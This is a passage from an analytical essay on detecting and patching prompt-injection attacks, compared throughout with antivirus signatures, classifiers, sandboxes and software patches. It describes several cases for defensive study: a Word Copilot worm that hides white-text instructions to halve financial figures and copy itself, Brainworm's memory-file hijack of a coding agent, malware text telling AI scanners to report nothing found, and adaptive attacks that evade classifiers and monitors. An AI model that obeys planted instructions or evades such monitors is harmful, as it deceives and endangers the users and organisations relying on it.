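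These studies also can't show what share of all attackers reuse text. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they could find only payloads that contain them. Such a search would probably have missed the restructuring email that OpenAI published, as well as anything in a private mailbox.

The payloads that are easiest to match may also be the least dangerous. Khodayari and colleagues tested examples in 5,200 trials with 13 models. The models complied at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Google also saw little sophistication, although its count of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Matching known phrases is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and removes the most common attempts, as signatures did for mass-produced malware.

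False alarms are a bigger problem for phrases than for byte patterns. Khodayari and colleagues' phrases produced 31,206 matches, and about half were not injections. In the general web crawl, only 43% of matches were injections. The other matches included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Such articles often quote a payload in full, whereas an article about a virus rarely contains a working copy of it. An assistant that reads the quoted payload may follow it despite the quotation marks.

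The confirmed injections didn't all come from attackers either. Khodayari and colleagues classed 4,093 as attempts to protect data, for example by forbidding a model to train on a page, and 3,096 as attempts to expose AI bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Nearly all of these, like the hostile ones, contained an instruction to drop the current task and do something else. A rule that looks for this instruction would flag both a website's trap for bots and an attack on the bot's user, without distinguishing between them.

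To deal with false alarms, Google first matched phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage, and finally had people review the results. NOVA, an open-source tool with a syntax inspired by YARA, can combine the first two steps in a single rule. A NOVA rule can look for keywords, measure how close a text is in meaning to an example, and use a language model to check whether the text fits a description. According to Nova Hunting, the project has a public collection of rules and connects to PromptIntel, a catalogue of adversarial prompts. dogesec, which works on threat intelligence, stores NOVA rules instead of literal prompts because it considers string comparison too brittle.

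In a rule that combines keywords, similarity in meaning and a language model's judgment, only the keywords are a signature in the antivirus sense. Whoever writes the rule has to choose a similarity threshold, and a looser one catches more paraphrases but also more innocent text. The language model's output may change with the model or even between runs, whereas matching a byte pattern gives the same result every time. None of the three conditions shows who wrote "forward this to the whole team" unless the application supplies that information along with the text.

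## Whether antivirus-style detection works on prompts

In October 2025, Dane Stuckey of OpenAI compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s. Willison quotes him as saying that OpenAI had prioritised "rapid response systems" to identify and block attack campaigns, an approach similar to that of antivirus companies. Michael Bargury, a security researcher who had been comparing prompt injection with malware for almost two years, accepted the comparison but argued that giant lists of bad prompts will fail just as antivirus lists did. He also argued that training a model against known attacks only hides the list in the model's weights.

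Bargury mainly argues that blocking one more payload achieves little, because attackers now generate payloads automatically and always have more that work. Willison had warned that rapid response would come too late for the first victims of a "zero-day" injection, borrowing the usual term for an attack that defenders haven't seen before. Bargury dislikes the term here because new payloads are so easy to get.

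Rapid blocking can still protect most users from an attack that reuses the same payload. If someone sends one payload to 10,000 users and OpenAI blocks it after the first 100 have received it, the other 99% are safe. But if every email is worded differently, a block that covers only wordings OpenAI has already seen protects nobody. Willison likes the plan because OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new attacks. OpenAI also runs the model on its own servers, so a new block can take effect for everyone at once. In the early 2000s, by contrast, a new antivirus signature protected a computer only after its owner had downloaded it.

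Bargury is too hard on lists, which are still an easy way to remove mass-produced malware and recurring injection templates. Antivirus companies dealt with the limits of lists by adding classifiers trained on examples, test runs in a sandbox, and monitoring of what programs do, all of which have counterparts for prompts. By December 2025, OpenAI was also using "rapid response loop" more broadly, for a process of looking for new attacks itself and retraining the model against them, which is closer to patching than to keeping a list.

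### Fred Cohen's proof

No antivirus layer can be perfect. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can tell viruses from other programs without ever making a mistake. Suppose that a detector D takes any program and always gives the right answer, "virus" or "not a virus". Anyone can then write a program, CV, that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

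```
if D(CV) = "virus":  do nothing
otherwise:           infect another program
```

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing and so isn't a virus. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects another program and so is one. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

The proof shows that every detector misjudges at least one program. It doesn't show how many such programs there are, or that anyone will write them. A detector can also still avoid one kind of error by accepting the other. For example, a scanner that flags every file misses no viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that researchers should aim for methods that work well in practice. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, replace Cohen's question with one they call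 risk assessment of security hazards, and show that a program can answer it for a large class of program behaviours.

A similar puzzle arises for prompts if an agent can run the scanner as a tool. An email could tell the agent to scan the email and forward it only if the scanner finds nothing. If the agent always obeyed, the scanner would be wrong whatever its answer. Real agents obey only some of the time, so the scanner would not necessarily be wrong.

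Payloads are hard to detect mainly because a defender who scans an email in advance often doesn't know the context in which a model will read it. Whether "forward this to the whole team" is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user asks for, and no amount of computing can recover that from six words. Fred Cohen's detector, by contrast, fails even though it can examine the whole program. His undecidability result depends on programs that can run for any length of time, but a model stops at a length limit. For a single response, with a known context and fixed settings, a defender could simply run the model and look at the output.

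Perfect detection is not achievable in either field, so detectors are best judged by how often they are wrong and how much worse they get when attackers adapt to them.

### Classifiers and the base rate

A learned classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score new items. Antivirus companies use classifiers on program files. For prompts, the classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores above it. Because the classifier generalises from its examples, it can catch some paraphrased attacks that are not on any list, so it suits prompts better than a signature does.

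The weakness of a classifier that detects prompt injection payloads is false alarms. Suppose users give an assistant 1,000,000 documents, of which 10 contain a payload. If the classifier catches 95% of payloads and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean documents, it will flag about 5,000 clean documents and 9 or 10 that contain payloads.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents with a payload | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
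| Clean documents | 5,000 | 994,990 | 999,990 |

The classifier raises about 5,010 alerts, and only 9.5 of them are real, or roughly 1 in 500. In general, if π is the share of documents with a payload,

P(payload | alert) = (catch rate × π) / (catch rate × π + false alarm rate × (1 − π))

When π is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Catching every payload instead of 95% would barely change that share. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one clean document in 105,000. A long byte pattern from the middle of a virus can match clean files that rarely, so antivirus software can remove a matching file without asking anyone. A classifier that acted automatically would discard one clean document in 200.

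An assistant that reads 50 documents a day would raise a false alarm about every four days and encounter a real payload about once every five and a half years, by which time most users would have stopped reading the alerts.

The assumed rate of 10 per million is plausible for the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues confirmed roughly 13 injections per million web addresses, though not all were hostile. The rate could be far higher in a mailbox under attack. If 1 document in 1,000 had a payload, about one alert in six would be real.

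Running a second classifier on the flagged documents could reduce the number of false alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 9 real alerts and 25 false ones would remain, so more than a quarter would be real. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an article that quotes an injection will probably set off both classifiers, and an unusually polite payload may get past both.

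A scanner could also look for emails that differ from a user's ordinary mail. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports testing this on a reproduction of the Morris II attack with Falcon3, a newer open model. The researchers compared the emails by meaning, much as an assistant's search software does. The worm email was not an outlier, and it was close in meaning to two ordinary emails, at least one of them about Libya. The evidence is thin, because the test covered only one prompt and one way of measuring meaning. The result isn't surprising, though, because a payload takes up only part of an email and the rest can be about anything.

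### When the attacker adapts

A detector's error rate measures its performance on a particular set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks tailored to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

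Four of the 12 defences were classifiers that filter what goes into or comes out of a model. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to beat the defences, and they found successful attacks in every scenario. Many of the payloads that worked looked like ordinary office text. To catch them, the operator would have to lower the detection threshold, which would cause more false alarms, and the classifiers already raised more of these than the other defences. Because few of the many documents scanned contain payloads, even a small increase in the false alarm rate means thousands more alerts.

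The test was deliberately harsh. The automated attacker could see the classifier's verdict and score after each attempt, and the researchers set no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, however much computing it took. An attacker who plants text on a web page and never learns whether the filter flagged it has a harder job. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks, but found that combining several did not solve the problem.

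Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 showed that newer models resist adapting attackers better. The tests measured the model's own resistance, without extra defences, so they don't show that classifiers have improved. Willison's objection to Stuckey's plan still applies. He writes that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

Malware authors also adapt to detection. They can test a new program against commercial scanners before releasing it and change it until none of them flags it, though code is harder to vary than prose.

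### Scanners that a payload can address

Some companies use a large language model as the scanner, since it can judge what a text is meant to do. This requires an extra model run for every item. The scanner also has the payload in its context, so the payload can contain instructions for the scanner.

Malware authors have tried to fool AI detectors by putting instructions in program files. The Stack reports that in June 2025 someone anonymously uploaded a crude piece of malware called Skynet to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners. The malware contained a sentence telling any AI that examined it to report that it had found no malware. When The Stack's journalists gave the sentence to consumer chatbots, ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar complied and Claude declined. The attempt failed every time in better-guarded production systems. A consultant at the security company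 Check Point doubted that the attempt was sophisticated and thought that most models used for detection should have adequate protection.

A year later, attackers tried a subtler method, starting a malicious file with text meant to make the model refuse to read on. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (David Cohen, 2026) describes this method in a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. If the model refused, an automated pipeline that treats a missing answer as "nothing found" would let the package through.

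Cohen and his colleagues at the software security company JFrog gave the file to several models. Claude's safety filter cut off the analysis in every setup they tried. Gemini's filter did so when they called the model from a program, but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model on a local computer read the file to the end and identified both the planted text and the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malware correctly before the filter replaced its answer, so the attackers hadn't deceived it.

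Cohen advises treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to another kind of check. Ordinary rules would have caught this package because it was supposed to contain only type definitions, yet on installation it ran a program that decoded and executed a large block of disguised code. The planted text was also evidence of malice, since there is little reason for a legitimate package to include text addressed to a malware scanner. Such text is weaker evidence on web pages, where site owners also write instructions to AI systems for harmless reasons.

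Conventional antivirus software has had a similar weakness. A scanner has to parse a file to inspect it, and the parsing code has sometimes contained exploitable errors. In 2017, for example, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its malware scanner that let a specially made file take control of a computer when it was scanned. Such an attack can do more damage than an attack on an AI scanner, which can usually only cause a wrong verdict or no verdict. But Microsoft could correct the faulty code, whereas no single faulty line causes a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

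### Test runs in a sandbox

A sandbox detects a payload by its effects, so detection doesn't depend on recognizing the wording. An antivirus company runs a suspicious file on a sealed-off computer and watches what it does, such as whether it starts encrypting documents. A defender can likewise give a suspicious email to a copy of the assistant whose tools record each call without carrying it out. If the copy tries to send a file to a stranger, the defender has caught the payload.

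Running a model once on an email reveals less than running a program once, because a payload may work only some of the time. To be 95% sure of catching a payload that works 5% of the time, a tester would need to run the model 59 times per document, or 59 million times for a million documents. The tester also has to guess what the user will ask and what else will be in the context.

Two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested resemble a sandbox. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably changed its behaviour. This test doesn't require guessing what the user asked for, but it measures only whether the text disrupts that one task. The tailored attacks got past it in every case.

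MELON runs the test at the moment of use, when the user's real request and documents are available. It runs the model normally and records the tool calls, then runs it again on the same material with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If a tool call appears in both runs, the material must have prompted it, because the second run doesn't include the user's request. The tailored attacks succeeded against MELON 76% of the time even when the attackers didn't know how it works. Some payloads happened to take effect only in the real run, as one would expect when the outcome depends on context and chance. When the attackers knew the full design, the success rate was 95%.

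Antivirus companies have the same problem with malware that stays inactive when it detects a sandbox, but they can make the sandbox look more like a real computer. That fix doesn't work for MELON, because its test depends on giving the model a different request.

### Brainworm and what endpoint tools see

Companies also monitor programs while they run, using software usually called endpoint tools. These tools record which processes start on a computer, what started them, which files they change and which servers they contact. When something suspicious happens, the tools trace the chain of processes back to its origin.

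*Brainworm* (Turner, 2026) shows what happens to this method when the malware is text. Coding agents such as Claude Code start each session by loading a memory file of notes on the user's projects and preferences. Mitchell Turner, who works at the security company Origin, used instructions in such a file to make the agent register with a control server, check repeatedly for tasks written in English, carry them out and report back. In one demonstration, the hijacked agent surveyed the local network. Despite its name, Brainworm doesn't copy itself. Turner wanted to demonstrate only persistence and remote control.

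The agent used only its own tools, so there was no malicious program to find. An endpoint tool tracing the network survey to its source would find Claude Code, which the developer had installed on purpose and which routinely runs commands and contacts servers. The operating system's records don't include the sentence that led the model to issue a command. Monitoring the memory file wouldn't reliably identify an attack either. Turner points out that Notepad now includes Microsoft's Copilot, so a record that Notepad changed the file doesn't show whether the user, the assistant or an attacker wanted the change.

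Turner's example doesn't quite support his conclusion that most existing defences are irrelevant to malware of this kind. The agent's commands and connections are as visible as any others, and a coding agent that surveys the network is unusual enough for a rule to flag, much as Splunk's rules flag LameHug by its circumstances. Turner gives no results from an actual endpoint product. He also admits that Brainworm is easy to notice, since users can see it working on their screens and Claude's safeguards sometimes catch it. He does show that an endpoint tool can no longer rely on finding a bad process first, and has to determine whether a good process is doing something its user didn't want.

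### Monitoring tool calls

The software that connects a model to its tools is better placed to decide this because it has the user's request, a record of what the agent has read since, and the exact call that the model proposes. Brodt and colleagues describe a check, which they call runtime intent validation, that compares each proposed action with the user's goals and the company's policies before the tool runs. It can block the action or refer it to a person. In the example of the supplier's proposal with a hidden sentence, the user asked only for a summary, so a call to the email tool is out of place no matter how the attacker phrased the sentence.

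This gives the check an advantage over a classifier that scans incoming text, because new wordings don't make the check out of date. Brodt and colleagues therefore rate its maintenance effort as low and that of injection classifiers as high. These ratings are their judgements rather than measurements, and they give no error rates for either method.

The base rate is also more favourable, because an assistant takes risky actions far less often than it reads documents. Suppose that while processing the same million documents, the assistant sends something outside the company 20,000 times and obeys 3 of the 10 payloads. A monitor with the same error rates as the classifier would catch 2.85 of the 3 on average and raise about 100 false alarms. Roughly 1 alert in 36 would be real, instead of 1 in 500. These numbers are invented, but a larger share of alerts will be real whenever checking actions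 instead of documents reduces the number of items to check by a larger factor than the number of attacks.

The check works better when the user has delegated less. "Summarise this proposal" rules out almost every tool call, whereas "handle my routine mail" permits most of what an attacker might want. With the broader request, the monitor has to judge whether a particular reply is routine, which again means telling a colleague's request from a stranger's. If a language model makes that judgement, it may also read text that the attacker wrote, for instance in the body of the email that the assistant is about to send.

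Brodt and colleagues also mention canary tokens, unique strings that a company plants in its confidential data. If one appears in an outgoing message, the data has leaked. This is signature matching, but the defender chooses the signature, so the attacker's wording doesn't matter. A random string almost never occurs by accident, so there should be few false alarms. However, the alert comes only after the assistant has accessed the data, and only if the string survives when the model summarises or rewrites what it has read.

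### A detector for replication

A self-copying payload makes the model's output resemble part of its input, however the payload is worded. Stav Cohen and colleagues used this resemblance to build the Virtual Donkey, a detector for Morris II.

After the assistant drafts an email and before anyone sends it, the detector compares the draft with each email in the model's context. It uses three standard measures of text overlap. One counts exact matches between sequences of words, another allows partial matches, and the third finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. A simple statistical classifier takes the highest score on each measure and estimates whether the draft contains a copied payload. If the classifier flags the draft, the detector warns the user, who decides whether to send it. The method needs no extra run of a language model.

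In the main test, the detector caught every worm and flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts. The researchers then tried it on worms with different goals, worms with other jailbreaks, and a different collection of emails. The table shows the results at the default threshold, and the false alarm rate when they adjusted the threshold until the detector only just caught every worm.

| Test | Worms caught, default threshold | False alarms, default threshold | False alarms when catching every worm |
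|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that imitates a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Phishing worm | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Advertising worm | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original worm, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default threshold, the detector worked well on new worms but less well on new emails, where it flagged about one in eight harmless drafts. When the threshold was set to catch every worm, the detector was useless in four of the six tests. This may be partly because the researchers labelled a draft as a worm whenever the payload was in the model's context, even if the model didn't copy it. Some of the "missed" worms may therefore be drafts that would infect nobody because the model ignored the payload.

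An outbreak can die out without perfect detection, although Stav Cohen and colleagues call it essential. In the permissive setting from the discussion of spread, each infected assistant infects 1.28 others (R = 1.28), so stopping 22% of the copies would bring R below 1. Stopping 93.6%, the detector's worst result at the default threshold, would reduce R to 0.08. If only half of all assistants had the detector, R would be about 0.68. Both figures assume that the software holds back every flagged draft. If users could send flagged drafts anyway and stopped only 13.6% of them, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, R would be 1.12.

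As Brodt and colleagues note, the detector acts only once an assistant is infected, and it cannot detect a payload that steals a file without copying itself. It also does not cover worms that spread through something other than the text of their emails, such as AgentWorm's add-on.

The detector's designers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it, and they warn that it might be vulnerable to them. To keep an outbreak growing in the permissive setting, a worm would need to get more than 78% of its copies past the detector. Nasr and colleagues exceeded that rate against most of the defences they attacked, but they could tailor each payload to its target. A worm has to use much the same text on every assistant it reaches.

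## How model updates act as patches

A defender who can't recognise every payload can instead try to make the model stop obeying them. AI companies do this by retraining a model or replacing it with a newer one. People often call such an update a patch, though it works quite differently from an ordinary software patch.

### What a patch does

A software patch changes a program to remove an identified flaw. Its developers can test it against that flaw, and it protects only the machines that have it installed.

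Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name but copies in the whole name however long it is. An attacker can enter a much longer name, so that the excess spills into memory that controls the program. The patch can be a single line:

```
if length(name) > 64: reject the name
```

The patch stops every exploit for this flaw, even if attackers have written thousands of different ones, because each needs a name longer than 64 bytes. The developers don't have to collect the exploits first, and they can check the patch by reading the line or by trying names of 64 and 65 bytes.

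Real patches are often imperfect. Hellard's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday inadvertently takes down copy and paste in Excel* reports that after a security update, pasting could fail in four versions of Excel without any error message. A patch can also miss part of the flaw. Log4j, a widely used logging library, used to look up certain references in the text it recorded, and in December 2021 attackers began using such references to make it load their code. The first patch left some configurations exposed. Within days, the developers released another that stopped Log4j from looking up references in log messages. They could remove this feature because hardly anyone needs a log to act on the text it records, but an assistant that never acted on the text it read would be of little use.

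### Payloads before and after an update

Whether a model follows a payload's instructions depends on all its weights together, so its developers have no single line of code to correct. For a fixed application and user request, the effect of an update is easier to describe by comparing Wᵥ, the set of texts that work on version v of the model, with Wᵥ₊₁, the set that work on the next version. Since a payload may work only some of the time, "work" needs a threshold, such as success in at least 5% of runs.

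Texts that are only in Wᵥ have stopped working, texts in both sets have survived the update, and texts that are only in Wᵥ₊₁ have started to work. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 payloads on both versions and gets these invented results:

| | Work on the new version | Fail on the new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on the old version | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Failed on the old version | 10 | 790 | 800 |
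| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

This is a good update because it cuts the share of payloads that work from 20% to 4%. But a developer who retests only the 200 payloads that used to work will find the 30 that still work and miss the 10 that used to fail and now work. If the developer publishes only the two percentages, outsiders can't tell how many of the 40 working payloads failed before the update.

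Model updates sometimes disable payloads that developers weren't trying to block. Training a model to be better at programming, for example, changes many of the same weights that determine how it responds to an email. The gibberish sequences that researchers find by mathematical optimisation are probably the most fragile, because they are tuned to particular weights. A payload written as a plausible office email may be more likely to survive, because it relies on the model's general willingness to help, which developers want to keep. A later update could also accidentally make a disabled payload work again.

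An update that adds abilities can also add working payloads. If the new version accepts images and the old one didn't, every payload that works through an image is new. A likely example from text is "Fake Chain-of-Thought", a technique that, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), nearly always worked on GPT-5.1 but seldom works on GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the name, the attacker's text imitates the notes that a reasoning model writes to itself before it answers. Older models didn't write such notes, so the technique probably became effective only after developers trained models to reason this way.

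A newer or stronger model is also not necessarily more resistant to every kind of attack. Fable 5.1, for example, did better than Opus 5 against Anthropic's fixed attacks but worse against its adaptive attacker. The two models come from different product lines, so switching between them isn't an update in the usual sense, but a company that switched would probably have stopped some payloads and let in others.

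None of this measures how many payloads start working after a typical update. Average success rates can't show this, because they can fall while some payloads become more effective. To count these payloads, a developer would have to rerun the attacks that failed on the old version, which are less obviously useful than the ones that succeeded.

Attackers can also retest payloads after a model update. Someone with 10,000 payloads can run them all on the new version, and if 2% still work, 200 are ready to use. The attacker can then reword the other 9,800.

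### The Copilot for Word case

In 2026, Microsoft tried to stop a self-copying payload in Word, first with a product change and then with a model upgrade. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives a dated account of both attempts. Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, believes the attack is among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in a mainstream office suite.

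Copilot for Word can draft a document from other files. Måløy hid instructions in one such file in small white text. Word strips out colour and font size before passing a file's text to the model, so the model read the hidden passage like any other. The instructions were to halve every financial figure in the draft and to copy the whole payload into the finished document, again in white. Måløy presented the copying as a rule for tracking sources and keeping the text readable. Copilot did both without telling the user, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026).

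The payload spreads only when a user asks Copilot to draft or edit a document and a file containing the payload is among the sources. The user may attach that file, or Work IQ, the system that finds relevant material for Copilot, may select it. In one test, Work IQ selected the doctored file, a market analysis, even though it was in a different folder from the other sources. Måløy then made a second request without the market analysis, attaching only the infected first-quarter report. Copilot halved the figures in the second-quarter draft and added the payload to it.

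| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft, with videos and the exact payload |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a new editing feature, Edit with Copilot, as the first fix |
| 9 April | Måløy confirms that the original wording no longer works, and gets a different payload to work on the same day |
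| 10 April | Microsoft opens a second case |
| 8 June | At Microsoft's request, Måløy postpones publication to 15 July |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 as the second fix |
| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, with GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes, with the attack still working |

The first fix reached users four weeks after the report, and Måløy got past it within a week. According to his timeline, the second payload had a new task, manipulating financial figures, although news reports describe it as a rewording. The fix had not removed the flaw that both payloads used, which was that Copilot could treat a source file as part of the user's request.

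The result of the second fix is harder to interpret. Måløy's reproduction used GPT-5.6, which is newer than the model Microsoft had installed the day before, and he had modified the instructions again. The upgrade may well have stopped his earlier wording. It is unknown whether the modified version would have worked before the upgrade, so it could have survived the upgrade or started working only after it. The reproduction also shows only that the attack can work, not how often, so the upgrade could have made the payload much less reliable without stopping it. Still, it seems clear that Microsoft couldn't have solved the problem by moving straight to the newest model.

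In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, Microsoft says it has "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". It also refers to safeguards at several points and advises customers to install the latest updates and review AI-generated content. Måløy, however, writes that neither fix "closed the class", meaning the whole range of payloads that work the same way.

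Both accounts could be accurate if "findings" means the particular payloads Måløy submitted. Blocking a reported payload meets the second part of the definition of a patch in a narrow sense, since Microsoft can try the payload and see it fail. But a developer who responded to the 64-byte overflow by rejecting only one attacker's 500-byte name would not have patched it, so Måløy is right to hold Microsoft to the broader standard.

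Måløy thinks the model can't meet that standard, because it has to read a text to judge it, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* quotes him comparing this to having an interpreter run an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a model often ignores a payload it has read, while a program may take control as soon as it runs.

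Parts of the attack also depend on ordinary code, which Microsoft can patch in the usual way. For example, Word could leave out white-on-white text when it sends a file to the model, and block Copilot from writing any. Developers could check this change against every payload that relies on white text, whatever its wording. The change would not stop a payload in visible text, but a careful user might notice the text. Microsoft seems to accept the principle of enforcing security in code. In a June post on AI memory, which The Hacker News quotes, it wrote that "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary" and that deterministic systems should control access to memory.

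When Måløy published, The Hacker News found no entry for the Word attack in the main public vulnerability catalogues and no separate advisory from Microsoft. Word users could not look up the flaw, find a fixed version or compare it with the one they had installed, as customers can with ordinary software. A day later, Willison (2026) wrote that the full class of attack still had no mitigation and called this unsurprising. Microsoft gave no date for a mitigation. It can change a hosted product without announcing what it has changed, so an outsider may learn of a later fix only by trying the attack again.

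The case also fit poorly with the custom of coordinated disclosure, under which a researcher gives a company time, often 90 days, to release a patch before publishing. Måløy waited 144 days, including two weeks he offered after reproducing the attack in July. The custom depends on a fix being ready by the end of the wait. Since no fix was foreseeable for this class of attack, he argued that staying silent longer would leave organisations exposed to a risk they didn't know about. He described the mechanism but withheld the payload. This protects users less than withholding the exploit for an ordinary flaw, because anyone who understands the mechanism can write their own instructions, though they would still have to find wording that works.

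### What GPT-Red's results measure

OpenAI has evidence that updating a model can help a good deal when the developer trains it on attacks, although Microsoft's experience might suggest that updates achieve little.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, through self-play against a group of defending models that were trained at the same time. Each scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. GPT-Red was rewarded for causing a real failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still completing the task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI says this took as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which refine a model that has already learned to predict text. OpenAI then used the finished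 GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6.

OpenAI published these results on 15 July:

| Result | Model under attack | Type of injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, human testers in 13% | GPT-5.1 | Indirect |
| Six times fewer failures than OpenAI's best production model of four months earlier | GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, on OpenAI's hardest benchmark |
| GPT-Red succeeded in 0.05% of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct |
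| More than 97% accuracy on several benchmarks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, in browsing and developer tools |

The comparison with human testers measures how good GPT-Red is at attacking. It doesn't measure the benefit of training against GPT-Red, because the target was older than GPT-5.3, the first model that OpenAI trained using GPT-Red's predecessors. The human testers failed to break at least about five in six of the scenarios that GPT-Red broke, so a model that passes a test by human experts may still have many weaknesses that a more persistent attacker would find.

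OpenAI's announcement reports "six times fewer failures" but doesn't give the two failure rates. The drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and the remaining risk would be a hundred times higher in the first case. The benchmark also consists of direct injections, whereas a doctored Word document is an indirect one. For indirect injections, OpenAI says only that the latest model has saturated several benchmarks, so these can no longer show much improvement. The model may still fail on up to 3% of the cases, which is a lot for an assistant that reads thousands of documents.

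The rate of 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts, comes from scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, but the attacker was GPT-Red, whose injections GPT-5.6 had trained on. The result shows that the model learned to resist GPT-Red in unfamiliar settings, but not how well it would resist an attacker that uses different methods. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and measure again, since attacks tailored to a defence, like those of Nasr and colleagues, often succeed where others fail. OpenAI reports that it found new threats to its existing models as it scaled up self-play, and that further training helped against those too.

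Of these results, the improvement against Fake Chain-of-Thought looks most like a patch. OpenAI identified the technique, trained against it and measured a drop in its success rate from over 95% to under 10%. Unlike a list of blocked wordings, the training seems to have taught the model something general about the technique. But the overflow patch reduces the success rate of exploits of that bug to zero, whereas an attacker who can keep trying may still get through with a technique that works less than 10% of the time.

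OpenAI also tested whether the more robust model had become less capable or refused more legitimate requests, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. Few readers can check any of this, because OpenAI designed the attacker, most of the scenarios and the tests.

On the day OpenAI published these figures, Måløy got his payload to work on GPT-5.6. The two results are compatible because OpenAI averaged over a very large number of attempts, while Måløy needed only one wording that worked, in a product he had studied for months. Copilot also adds its own instructions and prepares documents in its own way, and OpenAI's scenarios may not resemble that setup. The time or money needed to find a working payload would be a better measure of an update's value than either result. If training raised the time needed from an hour to a month, that would matter a great deal to most victims, even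 though such attacks would still be possible.

### How far an update reaches

Companies can deliver model updates much faster than most software patches because a hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so users have nothing to install. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web, and a change to the hosted model can protect all of them on the same day. WannaCry's victims, by contrast, had not installed a patch that had been available for months.

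Microsoft has fixed other Copilot flaws in this way. Fortune (2025) reports that the company repaired EchoLeak, which could have let attackers obtain users' emails and files, before it affected any customers. Customers didn't have to do anything. In 2026, Microsoft likewise protected every customer against an attack in which a web page planted a false memory in Copilot.

However, hosting doesn't remove every delay. Måløy also found that hidden instructions in outside emails could manipulate Copilot in Outlook, for instance to change the meeting times in a daily summary. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* lists customer action as required. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, administrators have to switch on a label for external senders in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. Organisations that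 don't do this remain exposed, like the owners of unpatched machines. The new editing feature for Word was also still rolling out to customers in late July, almost four months after its first release.

Updating a hosted model also reveals less to attackers than releasing an ordinary patch. When a company releases a patch, attackers can compare the program before and after to locate the flaw, then attack people who haven't installed the patch yet. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so attackers can compare only its responses before and after the update.

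Developers who build on a hosted model can often pin a version and keep using it after a newer one comes out. Pinning protects an application from updates that would break it by changing the style or format of the model's output, and from payloads that start to work with the new version. But payloads that work on the pinned version keep working, and the number known to attackers can only grow until the developer moves to a newer version or the provider retires the old one.

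Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are closer to traditional software. The company that trained the model can publish an improved version, but each owner has to replace their old copy and may have to repeat any extra training and testing they did on it. Attackers can also download the model and try payloads on it as often as they like, without a provider who might notice.

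| | Who applies the update | When it takes effect | What stays vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Each owner | When the owner installs it | Unpatched machines |
| Hosted model | The provider | Usually at once, for everyone | Any user, if the attacker finds a new wording |
| Pinned version | The application's developer | When the developer changes version | Applications still on the old version |
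| Open-weight model | Each owner | When the owner replaces the copy | Old copies, possibly indefinitely |

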